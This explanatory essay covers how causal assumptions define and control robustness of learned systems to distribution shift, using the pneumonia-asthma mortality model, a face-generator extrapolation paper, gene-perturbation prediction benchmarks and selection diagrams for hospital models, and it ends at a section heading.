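# Choosing which robustness to new environments a learned system should have, and how causal assumptions help control the choice

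## What it means for a learned system to be robust to a new environment

Machine-learning systems learn patterns from data gathered under one set of conditions, and people then use them under different ones, such as another hospital, a later year, or a new rule about who gets treated. An environment is a set of conditions that produces data with its own distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a system trained on and that of the data it is used on, and data from any distribution other than the training one are out-of-distribution. Robustness is, roughly, the stability of a system under such shifts. Any learned system is robust to some changes and not to others. More robustness is not always better, because a system that keeps working in unfamiliar conditions can act there with less human help, for good or ill. In 2020 Besserve and co-authors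 suggested that causal models could show decision makers which robustness to enforce and which to leave out. Testing that suggestion requires a definition of "robust" that a given system can fail to meet, and a model of pneumonia risk from the 1990s illustrates most of what the definition must cover.

### A model that learned the admission policy

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that aimed to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia. The plan was to predict each patient's probability of death, admit the patients at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of the methods tested produced if-then rules that a doctor could read, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other people.

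The data did contain this pattern. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Without hospital care their risk would have been much higher, and a triage system that followed the rule would have sent them home.

Ordinary testing could not have caught this. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. They trained on a random 9,847 of these patients and tested on the other 4,352. When the models predicted survival for about 30% of the test patients, fewer than 1.5% of that group died, and the methods' error rates differed by at most one percentage point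 over the range the team examined. But the test patients were all inpatients, admitted under the same habits as the training patients, so the test could not distinguish a pattern that came from those habits from one that came from the biology of the lungs. The agreement among the eight methods doesn't rule out such a pattern either, since all eight learned from the same admissions.

The researchers knew about the gap in general terms. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the rule-learning work and state its assumption that inpatients with a very low death rate would die no more often if doctors treated them as outpatients. They planned to check this on a second database that included outpatients.

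The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided against trying them on patients. They could have repaired the asthma problem by dropping the feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could read them well enough to find. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the same 14,199 patients, one that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that early and aggressive treatment explains the last two as well. The 46 recorded features do not include whether a patient went to intensive care, so even the explanation for asthma rests on what doctors know about hospital practice rather than on the dataset.

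### What an intervention changes and what it leaves alone

A causal model makes that explanation precise. It is a graph of causes and effects, with a rule for each variable that produces it from its direct causes and some noise. In the notation of Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, the rule for variable $X_i$ is

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

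where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes (the "parents" in the graph) and $U_i$ for noise that is independent of the noise in every other rule. The rule for one variable is its mechanism. An intervention is a change to one mechanism while the others stay as they were. It can fix the variable at a constant value, or it can just alter the rule.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, posit a graph for the pneumonia case with four variables: pneumonia, asthma, admission to intensive care, and death. In words, death depends on the pneumonia, on asthma and on intensive care, and intensive care depends on asthma. So asthma affects death along two routes. The direct route is harmful. The route through intensive care is protective, and it exists only because of what hospitals do with asthmatic patients. Since the data have no column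 for intensive care, a model fitted to them blends the two:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{pneumonia, asthma}) = \sum_{i} P(\text{death} \mid \text{pneumonia, asthma}, i)\; P(i \mid \text{asthma})$$

Here $i$ is "yes" or "no" for intensive care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% die without it, and that hospitals send 95% of them to intensive care. Their overall death rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25%, or 6%. If 11% of other patients die, a model will correctly predict that asthmatic patients are at lower risk. If a hospital then uses the model to decide admissions and sends all its asthmatic patients home without intensive care, 25% of them die. The death rates with and without intensive care are the same as before, but the hospital changed its admission policy, $P(i \mid \text{asthma})$, by using the model, so deployment was the intervention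 that created the new environment.

This way of reasoning relies on what Schölkopf and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that changing one mechanism in a system does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Their example uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between them. But the physics by which altitude produces temperature is about the same in both, so a rule for predicting temperature from altitude should carry over. A rule for predicting altitude from temperature may not, because it depends on how many high stations each country has.

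The same principle explains why an outcome's distribution, given all its direct causes, survives interventions on other variables. A causal model splits the joint distribution of all its variables into one factor per mechanism:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$$

An intervention on a variable other than the outcome $Y$ replaces that variable's factor but leaves the factor $P(Y \mid \mathrm{PA}_Y)$ unchanged, so a predictor that uses $P(Y \mid \mathrm{PA}_Y)$ stays correct. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with first formalising this point. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) notes that it holds only in environments where nobody has intervened on the outcome itself. For example, a new antibiotic would change how pneumonia leads to death, so even a predictor built on all the direct causes of death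 would go wrong.

A stable predictor uses a relationship that stays the same across a declared set of environments. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that if the hospitals' data had recorded intensive care, the distribution of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have been stable, because differences in admission policy would not affect it. That is right for their graph, but it depends heavily on the graph's assumptions. Doctors presumably also send patients to intensive care because they look very ill, and very ill patients die more often. If the records miss some of that severity, patients in intensive care will be sicker under one policy than under another, and the death rate given the recorded variables will change with the policy. Including all the direct causes of death is therefore a strong requirement. The independence of mechanisms is also an assumption. A policy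 that overfilled intensive care could make the care worse, and then a change in admissions would have changed the mechanism for death.

A further problem, which no extra column would have fixed, is that every patient in the data was in hospital. "No intensive care" therefore meant an ordinary ward, while under the triage system it would often mean a bed at home. Predicting deaths at home from these records would be extrapolation, which means predicting what would happen under a change never seen in training. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) cites a 2021 result by Ahuja and co-authors that, even in a simple linear setting, out-of-distribution generalisation is impossible without an assumption that the causal features overlap in range between environments. Ambrosino and colleagues could rely only on their assumption that low-risk inpatients would do as well at home.

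The second database partly filled that gap. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients from five institutions, some treated in hospital and some as outpatients. It also widened the outcome beyond death to include severe complications and admission to intensive care for causes such as respiratory failure. Under that definition, some asthmatic patients whom intensive care saved would count as having bad outcomes, which should weaken the misleading pattern. But doctors still chose each patient's care, so if they rarely sent asthmatic patients home, the data would contain little about how such patients fare there. In 1997 the Pittsburgh team had recommended validating the predictions, preferably through randomised trials. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would remove the link between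 asthma and admission, but as Caruana and colleagues note, it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care for the sake of cleaner data.

### Robustness as a relation with four parts

So was the pneumonia model robust? The question has no answer as it stands. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that robustness is a relation and that a claim of robustness has to fill in four places. The target is the thing that should stay stable. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes to the modifier that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In their formula, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ over the domain $D_M$, with tolerance $\alpha_T$, if

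$$d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M$$

The function $d_T$ measures the distance between two values of the target. The notation $do(M)=m$ means that someone intervenes to set the modifier to $m$, rather than observing that it is $m$.

The assumption of Ambrosino and colleagues fits this form quite well. Their target was the death rate among patients whom the model labelled low risk. The modifier was the place of treatment, the domain ranged from a hospital bed to the patient's home, and the tolerance was zero, since they assumed deaths would not rise. Specifying these four parts makes the claim definite enough to be false, and asthma is a reason to think it was false.

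Each of the four matters, and the choice of target was already a medical decision. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among the patients labelled low risk. One set of rules achieved this: of the 1,521 test patients it labelled low risk, 15 died. Its overall accuracy was only 45%, against 90% for the most accurate set, because it classed so many eventual survivors as high risk. Someone who had targeted overall accuracy would have picked a different model and then checked the stability of the wrong quantity.

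The target can instead be the model's own predictions, with admission policy still the modifier. Because policy is not one of the model's inputs, the predicted risk for an asthmatic patient with given symptoms is the same under any policy. The predictions are therefore robust even at a tolerance of zero. This stability makes the model dangerous, because its predictions stay the same when a change in policy changes the true risk. Freiesleben and Grote count both predictions and performance in use as possible targets, and here the model is robust for the first but not for the second.

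The repairs raise a similar problem. Setting the asthma term to zero removes the misleading pattern, but the model then treats asthma as if it made no difference. If asthmatic patients' risk at home is much higher, the prediction is still too low. Caruana and colleagues also suggest redrawing the term so that asthma raises the risk, but an expert then has to supply the size of the increase, because it can't be estimated from these data. Dropping the feature and retraining may not fully remove the pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn that other terms shift when a correlated feature is removed, and wheezing is also an input.

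Freiesleben and Grote let the user choose the domain and the tolerance. They argue that a tool that supports clinical decisions should have a tighter tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A claim that a system is robust is therefore incomplete until someone specifies both the domain and the tolerance.

### Worst-case error and the set that someone has to choose

The words "for all" in the definition make robustness a worst-case notion. One bad case within the domain breaks it, however unlikely that case may be. Machine-learning researchers usually write the same idea in terms of error. For a predictor $f$, the expected error in environment $e$ is

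$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big]$$

where $X^e$ and $Y^e$ are the inputs and outcomes in that environment and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The worst-case error over a declared set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ is the largest of these values:

$$R^{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(f)$$

The set of environments is the most important part of the formula. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), it contains all possible experimental conditions for the system's variables, including hypothetical ones. Schölkopf and colleagues restrict it to the environments that a given set of interventions on a causal graph can produce. In both cases, the training data come from only a few of these environments. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, describes the task as using data from one set of environments to make predictions for a much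 larger set, and shows that causal predictors solve a problem of this kind in a linear setting.

A small example shows why. Let $Y = \beta X + U$, where $X$ causes $Y$ and $U$ is noise with mean zero, and let $Z$ be another variable that goes along with $Y$ in the training data without causing it. A predictor $bX + cZ$ puts some weight on each. If an intervention sets $X$ to $x$ and $Z$ to $z$, its expected squared error is

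$$\big((\beta - b)x - cz\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}[U^2]$$

When $x$ and $z$ can take any value, the first term is unbounded unless $b = \beta$ and $c = 0$. So the only predictor with a finite worst-case error uses the cause with its true coefficient and ignores $Z$. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* attributes the general linear result to Nicolai Meinshausen, for interventions of arbitrary strength on every variable except the outcome. This is a strong argument for causal predictors if changes that large could really happen. With smaller changes, a predictor that gives $Z$ some weight may do better, and the causal predictor can be less accurate in the average environment.

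A worst-case guarantee becomes useless if the set includes every conceivable environment. For any model that sorts patients into those who will live and those who will die, the set then includes an environment with the same patients in which every outcome is the opposite of the model's prediction. Every such model therefore has a worst-case error of 100%. A coin toss has a lower worst-case error, because it is wrong half the time in every environment. More training data would not help, because without restrictions on the set, the environments in the data provide no information about the others.

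This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does well on every possible problem. Freiesleben and Grote cite them to explain why a universal domain makes little sense. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) finds that even when some error is allowed, a guarantee needs structural assumptions that connect what the learner observed to where it will be tested. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives causal assumptions that role. A graph with a list of permitted interventions directly defines a set of environments, which makes causal assumptions a natural candidate, but the impossibility argument does not require the restriction to be causal. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) assumes only that the processes generating the data share some structure across environments. For linear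 predictors, it then derives how many training environments are enough for a guarantee that holds with high probability. This number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many environments, and a hospital network cannot produce those by collecting data from more patients at its existing sites.

Someone therefore has to choose the set, and a team that never discusses it still chooses one implicitly. When the pneumonia researchers split their database at random, they tested on new patients from the same hospitals under the same admission policy, so they had evidence only for that change. Their purpose required robustness to the move from hospital to home, for which they relied on the assumption they had written down and planned to check.

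They deserve credit for writing it down in 1995, before any model reached a patient. But the general statement did not identify the asthma problem. Finding it took a readable rule and someone who knew where hospitals sent asthmatic patients, and the number of similar patterns in the neural networks remained unknown. For any learned system, we need to ask which changes it should withstand, given its intended use. We also need to ask whether people can specify those changes in advance, in enough detail to build and test for them, or will discover them only after the system has learned the wrong thing.

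## Face generators: choosing which unseen changes a model can produce

If a model's parts correspond to mechanisms in the world, a team can specify changes in advance by deciding which parts to alter and how. *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021, develops this idea for neural networks that generate images. In the paper's ethical impact statement, the researchers say they expect causal principles to make artificial systems more robust in new environments and more autonomous, meaning that the systems act with less human direction or checking. They say this could have both good and bad outcomes for society, and that their approach offers a way to control "what kind of robustness should or should not be enforced", which gives decision makers information to guide their choices.

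In the paper, only its four authors make such a choice, but the mathematics is explicit enough to show what a decision maker would be choosing.

### A generator in two stages

The networks in question learn to produce new images that resemble a set of examples. They start from random numbers $Z$, pass them through a series of layers and output an image $X$. Besserve and colleagues cut the series at one hidden layer and treat the two halves as two mechanisms:

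$$V = f_1(Z), \qquad X = f_2(V)$$

Here $V$ is the output of the hidden layer. Suppose that $f_1$ and $f_2$ match two independent, real mechanisms behind the data. Then changing only $f_1$ lets the model extrapolate to the images that the same change would produce in the world.

Their first example concerns hair colour. Fluorescent hair is rare in CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, so a classifier trained on it may misread pictures of people with such hair. The team trained a variational autoencoder on the photographs. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The decoder can also generate new images from random codes. They sorted the channels of the decoder's last hidden layer into three clusters, found the one that controls hair, and reversed the sign of the weights that connect those channels to the output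 colours. This gave the faces pink hair. Swapping colour channels as well made the hair green or blue. The haircut stayed the same because earlier layers control its shape.

This required no labelled photographs, but a person had to recognise which cluster corresponded to hair. The method was meant to produce extra training images, much as developers of self-driving cars train on simulated scenes that are rare on real roads. The paper doesn't train a classifier on the pink-haired faces, so whether they help remains open.

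A toy "eye generator" illustrates more of the theory. Its first stage marks two points a fixed distance apart, and its second stage draws the same eye at each point. Stretching the first stage's output horizontally moves the eyes apart but keeps their shape, which is roughly how real faces differ. Stretching the finished picture moves the eyes apart and also makes them wider.

### Why a perfect fit leaves the stages open

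A network of this kind learns only from finished images, so nothing in the data fixes where one stage ends and the next begins. Take any invertible operation $\omega$ that the network's stages can absorb. Let the first stage finish by applying its inverse, and let the second stage begin by applying $\omega$. The two cancel:

$$(f_2 \circ \omega) \circ (\omega^{-1} \circ f_1) = f_2 \circ f_1$$

The new pair generates the same images as the old one. Besserve and colleagues prove that when both stages are invertible and the data determine the combined function, every pair that fits the data perfectly comes from the true pair in this way.

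Some of these alternatives are harmless. If the first stage doubles every value and the second halves it, stretching the first stage still moves the eyes apart. Other alternatives put part of the eye's shape into the first stage. Stretching that stage then distorts the eyes and, in the paper's illustration, adds periodic interference patterns. More images of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two pairs of stages, because both would fit those images too.

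Schölkopf and colleagues note that learning causal relations often requires data from several environments or the ability to intervene. The face generator had one collection of photographs and no interventions, so the missing information had to come from an assumption.

### The group of permitted changes

The assumption takes the form of a group, which in mathematics is a set of transformations that people can undo and can combine without leaving the set. Whoever builds the model picks a group $\mathcal{G}$ of changes to the first stage. Each change $g$ turns the fitted pair into a new generator, and together these generators produce a family of image distributions:

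$$\mathcal{M}(f_1, f_2) = \big\{\text{distribution of } f_2\big((g \cdot f_1)(Z)\big) \;:\; g \in \mathcal{G}\big\}$$

Two pairs are equivalent under the group if they produce the same family. Equivalence can be nearly as strict a requirement as recovering the true stages. For a one-dimensional version of the eye generator, with stretches as the group, Besserve and colleagues prove that a learned pair is equivalent to the true one only if its stages equal the true stages up to a constant factor (setting aside average brightness).

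Nobody can check equivalence directly, since the true stages are unknown. The paper therefore falls back on a weaker property, genericity. It uses a number $\varphi$ that summarises the output, such as the image's total power, and compares the value for the fitted pair with the average over all the changes in the group:

$$\rho = \frac{\varphi(f_1, f_2)}{\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\varphi(g \cdot f_1, f_2)\big]}$$

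A pair is generic if this ratio is 1. If the two stages are independent, the first should have no special relation to the second, so replacing it with a randomly stretched version should give about the same power. A ratio far from 1 suggests that the two stages have become adjusted to each other.

### An example with four numbers

Fourier analysis, which splits a picture into waves of different frequencies, turns the drawing of a shape at marked points into multiplication, frequency by frequency. Besserve and colleagues use this to simplify the generator to two lists of positive numbers, $b$ for the first stage and $a$ for the second. The data reveal only the product of the lists, entry by entry. With power as the summary, the ratio becomes

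$$\rho = \frac{\text{mean}(a^2 b^2)}{\text{mean}(a^2)\,\text{mean}(b^2)}$$

Suppose the true factors are $a = (1, 1, 2, 2)$ and $b = (1, 2, 1, 2)$, so their product is $(1, 2, 2, 4)$. The squares of the product average 6.25, and the squares of each factor average 2.5. The ratio is 6.25 / (2.5 × 2.5) = 1, so the true pair is generic.

Now let a network learn the factors by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which takes many small steps that each reduce the error on a random sample of data. For a single entry the error is $(C - ab)^2$, where $C$ is a noisy observation of the true product. With step size $\lambda$, one step changes the gap between the squared factors as follows:

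$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}^2 = (a^2 - b^2)\big(1 - 4\lambda^2 (C - ab)^2\big)$$

Without noise, and with very small steps, the gap stays constant, so the final split between $a$ and $b$ depends on where they started. With noise, $C - ab$ keeps moving away from zero, and each time it does, the gap shrinks a little. The factors therefore drift together while their product stays close to $C$. The direction of the drift depends on details of the algorithm. When the team updated $a$ first and then used the new value to update $b$, the solution instead drifted towards one with $b$ close to zero.

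Under the ordinary method, both lists in the example approach $(1, \sqrt{2}, \sqrt{2}, 2)$. Their product is still $(1, 2, 2, 4)$, so the fit is as good as before. But the squares of each factor now average 2.25, and the ratio rises to 6.25 / 5.0625, or about 1.23.

The difference matters when someone changes the first stage. A stretch rearranges the entries of $b$. With four entries, the stretches in the group multiply positions by 1, 2, 3 or 4 modulo 5 (keeping the remainder after division by 5). Under multiplication by 2, the new entry $k$ is the old entry $2k$ modulo 5, so the new list takes the old entries 2, 4, 1 and 3 in that order. The true $b$ becomes $(2, 2, 1, 1)$ and the true model gives $(2, 2, 2, 2)$. The learned $b$ becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 2, 1, \sqrt{2})$ and the learned model gives about $(1.41, 2.83, 1.41, 2.83)$.

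| Multiplier applied to the positions in $b$ | Output of the true model | Output of the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | (1, 2, 2, 4) | (1, 2, 2, 4) |
| 2 | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.41, 2.83, 1.41, 2.83) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 4, 4) | (1.41, 1.41, 2.83, 2.83) |
| 4 | (2, 1, 4, 2) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |

The models agree where there are data but disagree under every change. The output $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ appears in both columns, but the two families differ as a whole, so the learned pair is not equivalent to the true one.

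The ratio detects this error, but it can miss worse ones. With $a = (1, 2, 2, 4)$ and $b = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, the product is right and the ratio is exactly 1, so the model passes the test. But rearranging the entries of $b$ changes nothing, so the model gives $(1, 2, 2, 4)$ under every multiplier and cannot extrapolate at all. Besserve and colleagues prove only that equivalence implies genericity, under a condition on $\varphi$, and this example shows that the converse fails.

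Their own simulations of the eye generator show a similar limit. In 200 small runs, they added a penalty that pushes the ratio towards 1. The penalty at first brought the learned stages closer to the true ones, but after very many steps the solutions got worse again. The team suggests that further constraints may be necessary, such as penalties on other ratios.

### Stretching the hidden layers of a face generator

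The decoder trained on CelebA has four convolutional layers, called coarse, intermediate, fine and image level. To test extrapolation, the team stretched all the channels in one hidden layer horizontally by a factor of 1.5, then ran the result through the remaining layers. After 10,000 training steps, stretching the intermediate layer moved the eyes apart and mostly left each eye at its original size, as in the toy example. Stretching the fine layer worked less well, leaving slight vertical artefacts. After another 40,000 steps, stretching the fine layer produced worse pictures, with stronger interference patterns. The team suspects that the intermediate layer did better because it has more channels, which may limit how far any one of them can drift.

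The theory of drift predicts this decline, but longer training also changes many other things in a network. The penalty provides better evidence because it allows a comparison at the same number of steps. Another autoencoder was trained by alternating ordinary steps with steps that pushed the ratio towards 1 at the image, fine and intermediate levels. At 50,000 steps, its distortions had grown clearly less than those of the autoencoder trained only with ordinary steps.

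I would be more cautious about the error measure.

The error measure is the squared difference between the generated face and a copy of the original output stretched by 1.5. Stretching also widens the eyes themselves, so a model that moved the eyes apart and kept their shape perfectly would still show an error. There are also no photographs of the same people with wider-set eyes to compare with. The measure can be used to detect that pictures are breaking up, but not to confirm that they are right.

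A separate check compared the decoder with the encoder, which runs the process in reverse. If the decoder follows the causal direction, its successive layers should look independent, and the encoder's should not. The decoder's ratios did cluster near 1, while the encoder's were much more spread out. This supports the view that ordinary training already gives the decoder some of the desired structure, but it doesn't establish which changes to a face are possible in the world.

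### What a decision maker would be choosing

In this method, people exercise control mainly by choosing the group. Besserve and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is an application-dependent bias. They chose horizontal stretches because they knew before training that the distance between people's eyes varies. The training photographs didn't confirm this choice, because they correspond to only one member of the group, the one that changes nothing. A ratio near 1 doesn't confirm it either, because calculating the ratio requires choosing the group first.

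In another experiment, they stretched only the channels that control the eyes and got faces with disproportionate eyes, which they compare to cartoon characters. The network generated these as readily as it generated faces with wider-set eyes. People can tell which pictures could be photographs because they have seen many faces. But in their ethical statement, they recommend extrapolation for unprecedented climatic, economic and societal challenges, where nobody has comparable experience to check the results against.

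The changes must form a mathematical group, which also restricts what a decision maker can ask for. A group that contains a stretch of 1.2 must contain that stretch applied repeatedly, so "up to 20% wider" is not a group. Every change must be reversible, which rules out the many policies that fix a variable at a constant value. For example, a triage rule that sends every asthmatic patient home sets admission to intensive care to "no" for all of them. The guarantees also assume that the network fits the data perfectly and that the real process has the two-stage form, and a decision maker could not take either for granted.

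The paper gives even less support for the promise to control which robustness should *not* be enforced. Leaving a change out of the group does not stop a model from handling it. The pink-hair edit worked on a network that nobody had trained for that purpose. To withhold a kind of robustness, a team would have to show that the system fails or stops under the excluded change, and the paper contains no such experiment. It also does not measure autonomy, since none of its networks acts on anything.

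The method does offer a precise way to write down the assumption. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is the match between the model's output and the real process, the modifier is the first stage, and the domain is the group. If two people disagree about whether a certain stretch belongs in the domain, they can see what they disagree about. That is useful to a decision maker, but settling the disagreement would still require evidence from elsewhere.

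### Gene experiments, where a laboratory can check the answer

Cell biology can supply such evidence because laboratories can make an unseen change and measure the result. Researchers use CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene in living cells and record the activity of thousands of other genes. A model extrapolates if it correctly predicts the effect of altering a gene that nobody altered in the training data, or of altering a gene in a type of cell for which the training data include no alterations.

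As with faces, prediction requires assumptions. Without them, according to *Causal Cellular Context Transfer Learning (C3TL)* (2026), the effect of an intervention in a new type of cell could be arbitrarily different from its effect elsewhere. Similarly, *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) explains that training data with no intervention on a gene don't determine the effect of intervening on it, so predicting that effect requires side information. The paper also acknowledges that the usual assumptions for recovering hidden causal variables are generally untestable in real biological data. It therefore considers only new pairs of genes whose separate effects are in the training data. *Stable-Shift* (Dip and Zhang, 2026) describes the task for genes absent from training as inferring an effect from transferable knowledge about genes.

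For a while, large models were surprisingly bad at predicting the effects of gene perturbations. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models trained on large collections of cells, and two other deep-learning models. One test used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Adding the two single-gene effects gave a lower error than any of the models. In another test, on single genes absent from training, none of the deep models that could attempt the task consistently beat a linear model, or even the average response across the training genes.

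In that further test, one approach did perform consistently better: a linear model that had learned from interventions in a different cell line. Its predictions were better for genes that behaved similarly in both lines. Learning from atlases of unaltered cells gave only a small benefit, as one would expect if many different mechanisms fit the same observational data, just as many pairs of stages fit the same photographs.

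Other researchers blame the scoring. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint from October 2025, compares 13 measures on 14 datasets. It reports that common measures such as mean squared error are often poorly calibrated, and that deep models beat the simple baselines on better-calibrated ones. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from 2026, describes the question as unsettled and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended application. So the choice of target affects the conclusion here, as it did with the pneumonia rules.

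Results from November 2026 are still mixed. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a simple linear baseline beats every tested deep variant on intervention-specific measures. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a model that leads in 5 of 12 comparisons once simple baselines are included, and that tells interventions apart better than those baselines do. But on a new cell line measured with a new laboratory method, the five deep models the paper compares had errors of 0.14 to 0.20 in predicting expression levels, against 0.014 for a baseline that predicts no change.

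Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a public competition that tested transfer to new cells on a larger scale. The institute turned genes down in six cell lines and withheld all the results. Competitors saw only the unaltered cells and the list of genes, though they could train on any other data. The organisers used three of the lines for a live leaderboard and kept three for the final test. They scored the final entries on six measures because the previous year's contest had shown that people optimise for the score itself when it is narrow.

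A laboratory at the sequencing company Illumina (2026) won the Arc virtual cell competition. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, the leading teams started from real measurements in other cells and adjusted them to the new ones. Public data on one widely used cell line already covered 277 of the 300 test genes. Two independent researchers who had assembled 222 public datasets came second.

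Starting from other cells assumes that turning a gene down has a similar effect in all of them, and the organisers could measure how far that holds. When the ten best models on the leaderboard data predicted the effect of the same gene in different cell lines, their predictions had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the measured responses. The models had overestimated how similar the effects are across cell lines. Scores also fell on a brain-tumour line in which turning down one gene typically changed 102 others, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two final lines. Nobody could have corrected the face generator in this way, because it had no measured changes to compare with.

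*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 2026) reported clearer progress. The model, a joint project of Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, learns how each response differs from the average response, which the competition entries had largely missed. The team trained it on more than 564 million single-cell profiles, then fine-tuned it on data from 15,905 interventions. They tested it in 32 held-out settings, each with a declared kind of novelty, such as an unseen drug, cell type or donor. On a measure of changes in gene activity, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

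The team then used the model to look for compounds that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can target. They tested candidates absent from the training and evaluation data. Some increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells. The effects varied between cell lines, so a compound that works in one line would still need testing in others.

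## Intensive-care mortality models: naming the changes a prediction must ignore

Developers of hospital models have to reason in advance about what might change, because a hospital can't try out every admission policy or testing schedule the way a laboratory can turn down a gene and check a model's prediction. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) gives a procedure for this. Developers obtain a causal graph, list the mechanisms whose changes must not affect the predictions, and search for the most accurate predictor that is provably unaffected by those changes. The graph and the list together form an invariance specification. Unlike the group of transformations behind the face generator, the list names ordinary things such as the time of a blood test, so a doctor could read it and object to an entry.

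Other methods use data alone to find relationships that are the same in several training hospitals, and build a predictor on those. Subbaswamy and Saria object that the developers then don't know which changes the predictor will withstand. Their example is chest X-rays, which carry marks and other traces of the local equipment and imaging protocol. If the training hospitals use different equipment but the same protocol, a predictor that works in all of them may still fail at a hospital with another protocol.

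### Selection diagrams

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) uses selection diagrams to show which mechanisms may change. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced these diagrams in 2011. Each is a causal graph with extra nodes that point to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between environments. A mechanism without such a node is the same in every environment.

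Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of both cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart risk. The records don't include smoking. The effects of cancer and aspirin on pain should be the same in every hospital, but prescribing habits vary, so the extra node points to aspirin.

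Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients smoke, and that 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have lung cancer, or 10% overall. Without aspirin, 80% of cancer patients and 20% of other patients report chest pain. Aspirin halves both rates. An ordinary model learns the cancer risk for a patient who has chest pain and takes aspirin, which depends on who gets aspirin. In a hospital that prescribes it mostly to smokers, patients who take aspirin are more likely to smoke and therefore to have cancer.

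Subbaswamy and colleagues instead predict as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use by hand, at the value in the record. With $T$ for cancer, $C$ for chest pain and $A$ for aspirin, the formula is

$$P(T \mid C, do(A)) \propto P(T)\,P(C \mid T, A)$$

The prescribing policy doesn't appear in it. For a patient who has pain and takes aspirin, the term for cancer is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 and the term for no cancer is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The predicted risk of cancer is therefore 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or 31%.

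| Patients who get aspirin | True risk with pain and aspirin | Ordinary model trained under the first policy | Stable predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of smokers, 10% of non-smokers | 44% | 44% | 31% |
| 50% of both groups | 31% | 44% | 31% |
| 10% of smokers, 90% of non-smokers | 13% | 44% | 31% |

The stable predictor gives the same risk estimate under every policy, but that estimate is correct only where aspirin use is unrelated to smoking. In the first hospital, it ignores useful information. But its largest error in the table is 18 percentage points, compared with 31 for the ordinary model.

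The predictor's stability in this example depends on the assumed graph. Heart disease can also cause chest pain, so smokers may have more chest pain for reasons unrelated to cancer, but the graph omits this link between smoking and chest pain. If the link exists, $P(C \mid T, A)$ changes with the prescribing policy, because the policy affects how many aspirin users smoke. The supposedly stable predictor would then be unstable, and we could not tell this from the formula.

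### Three ways to cut an unstable link

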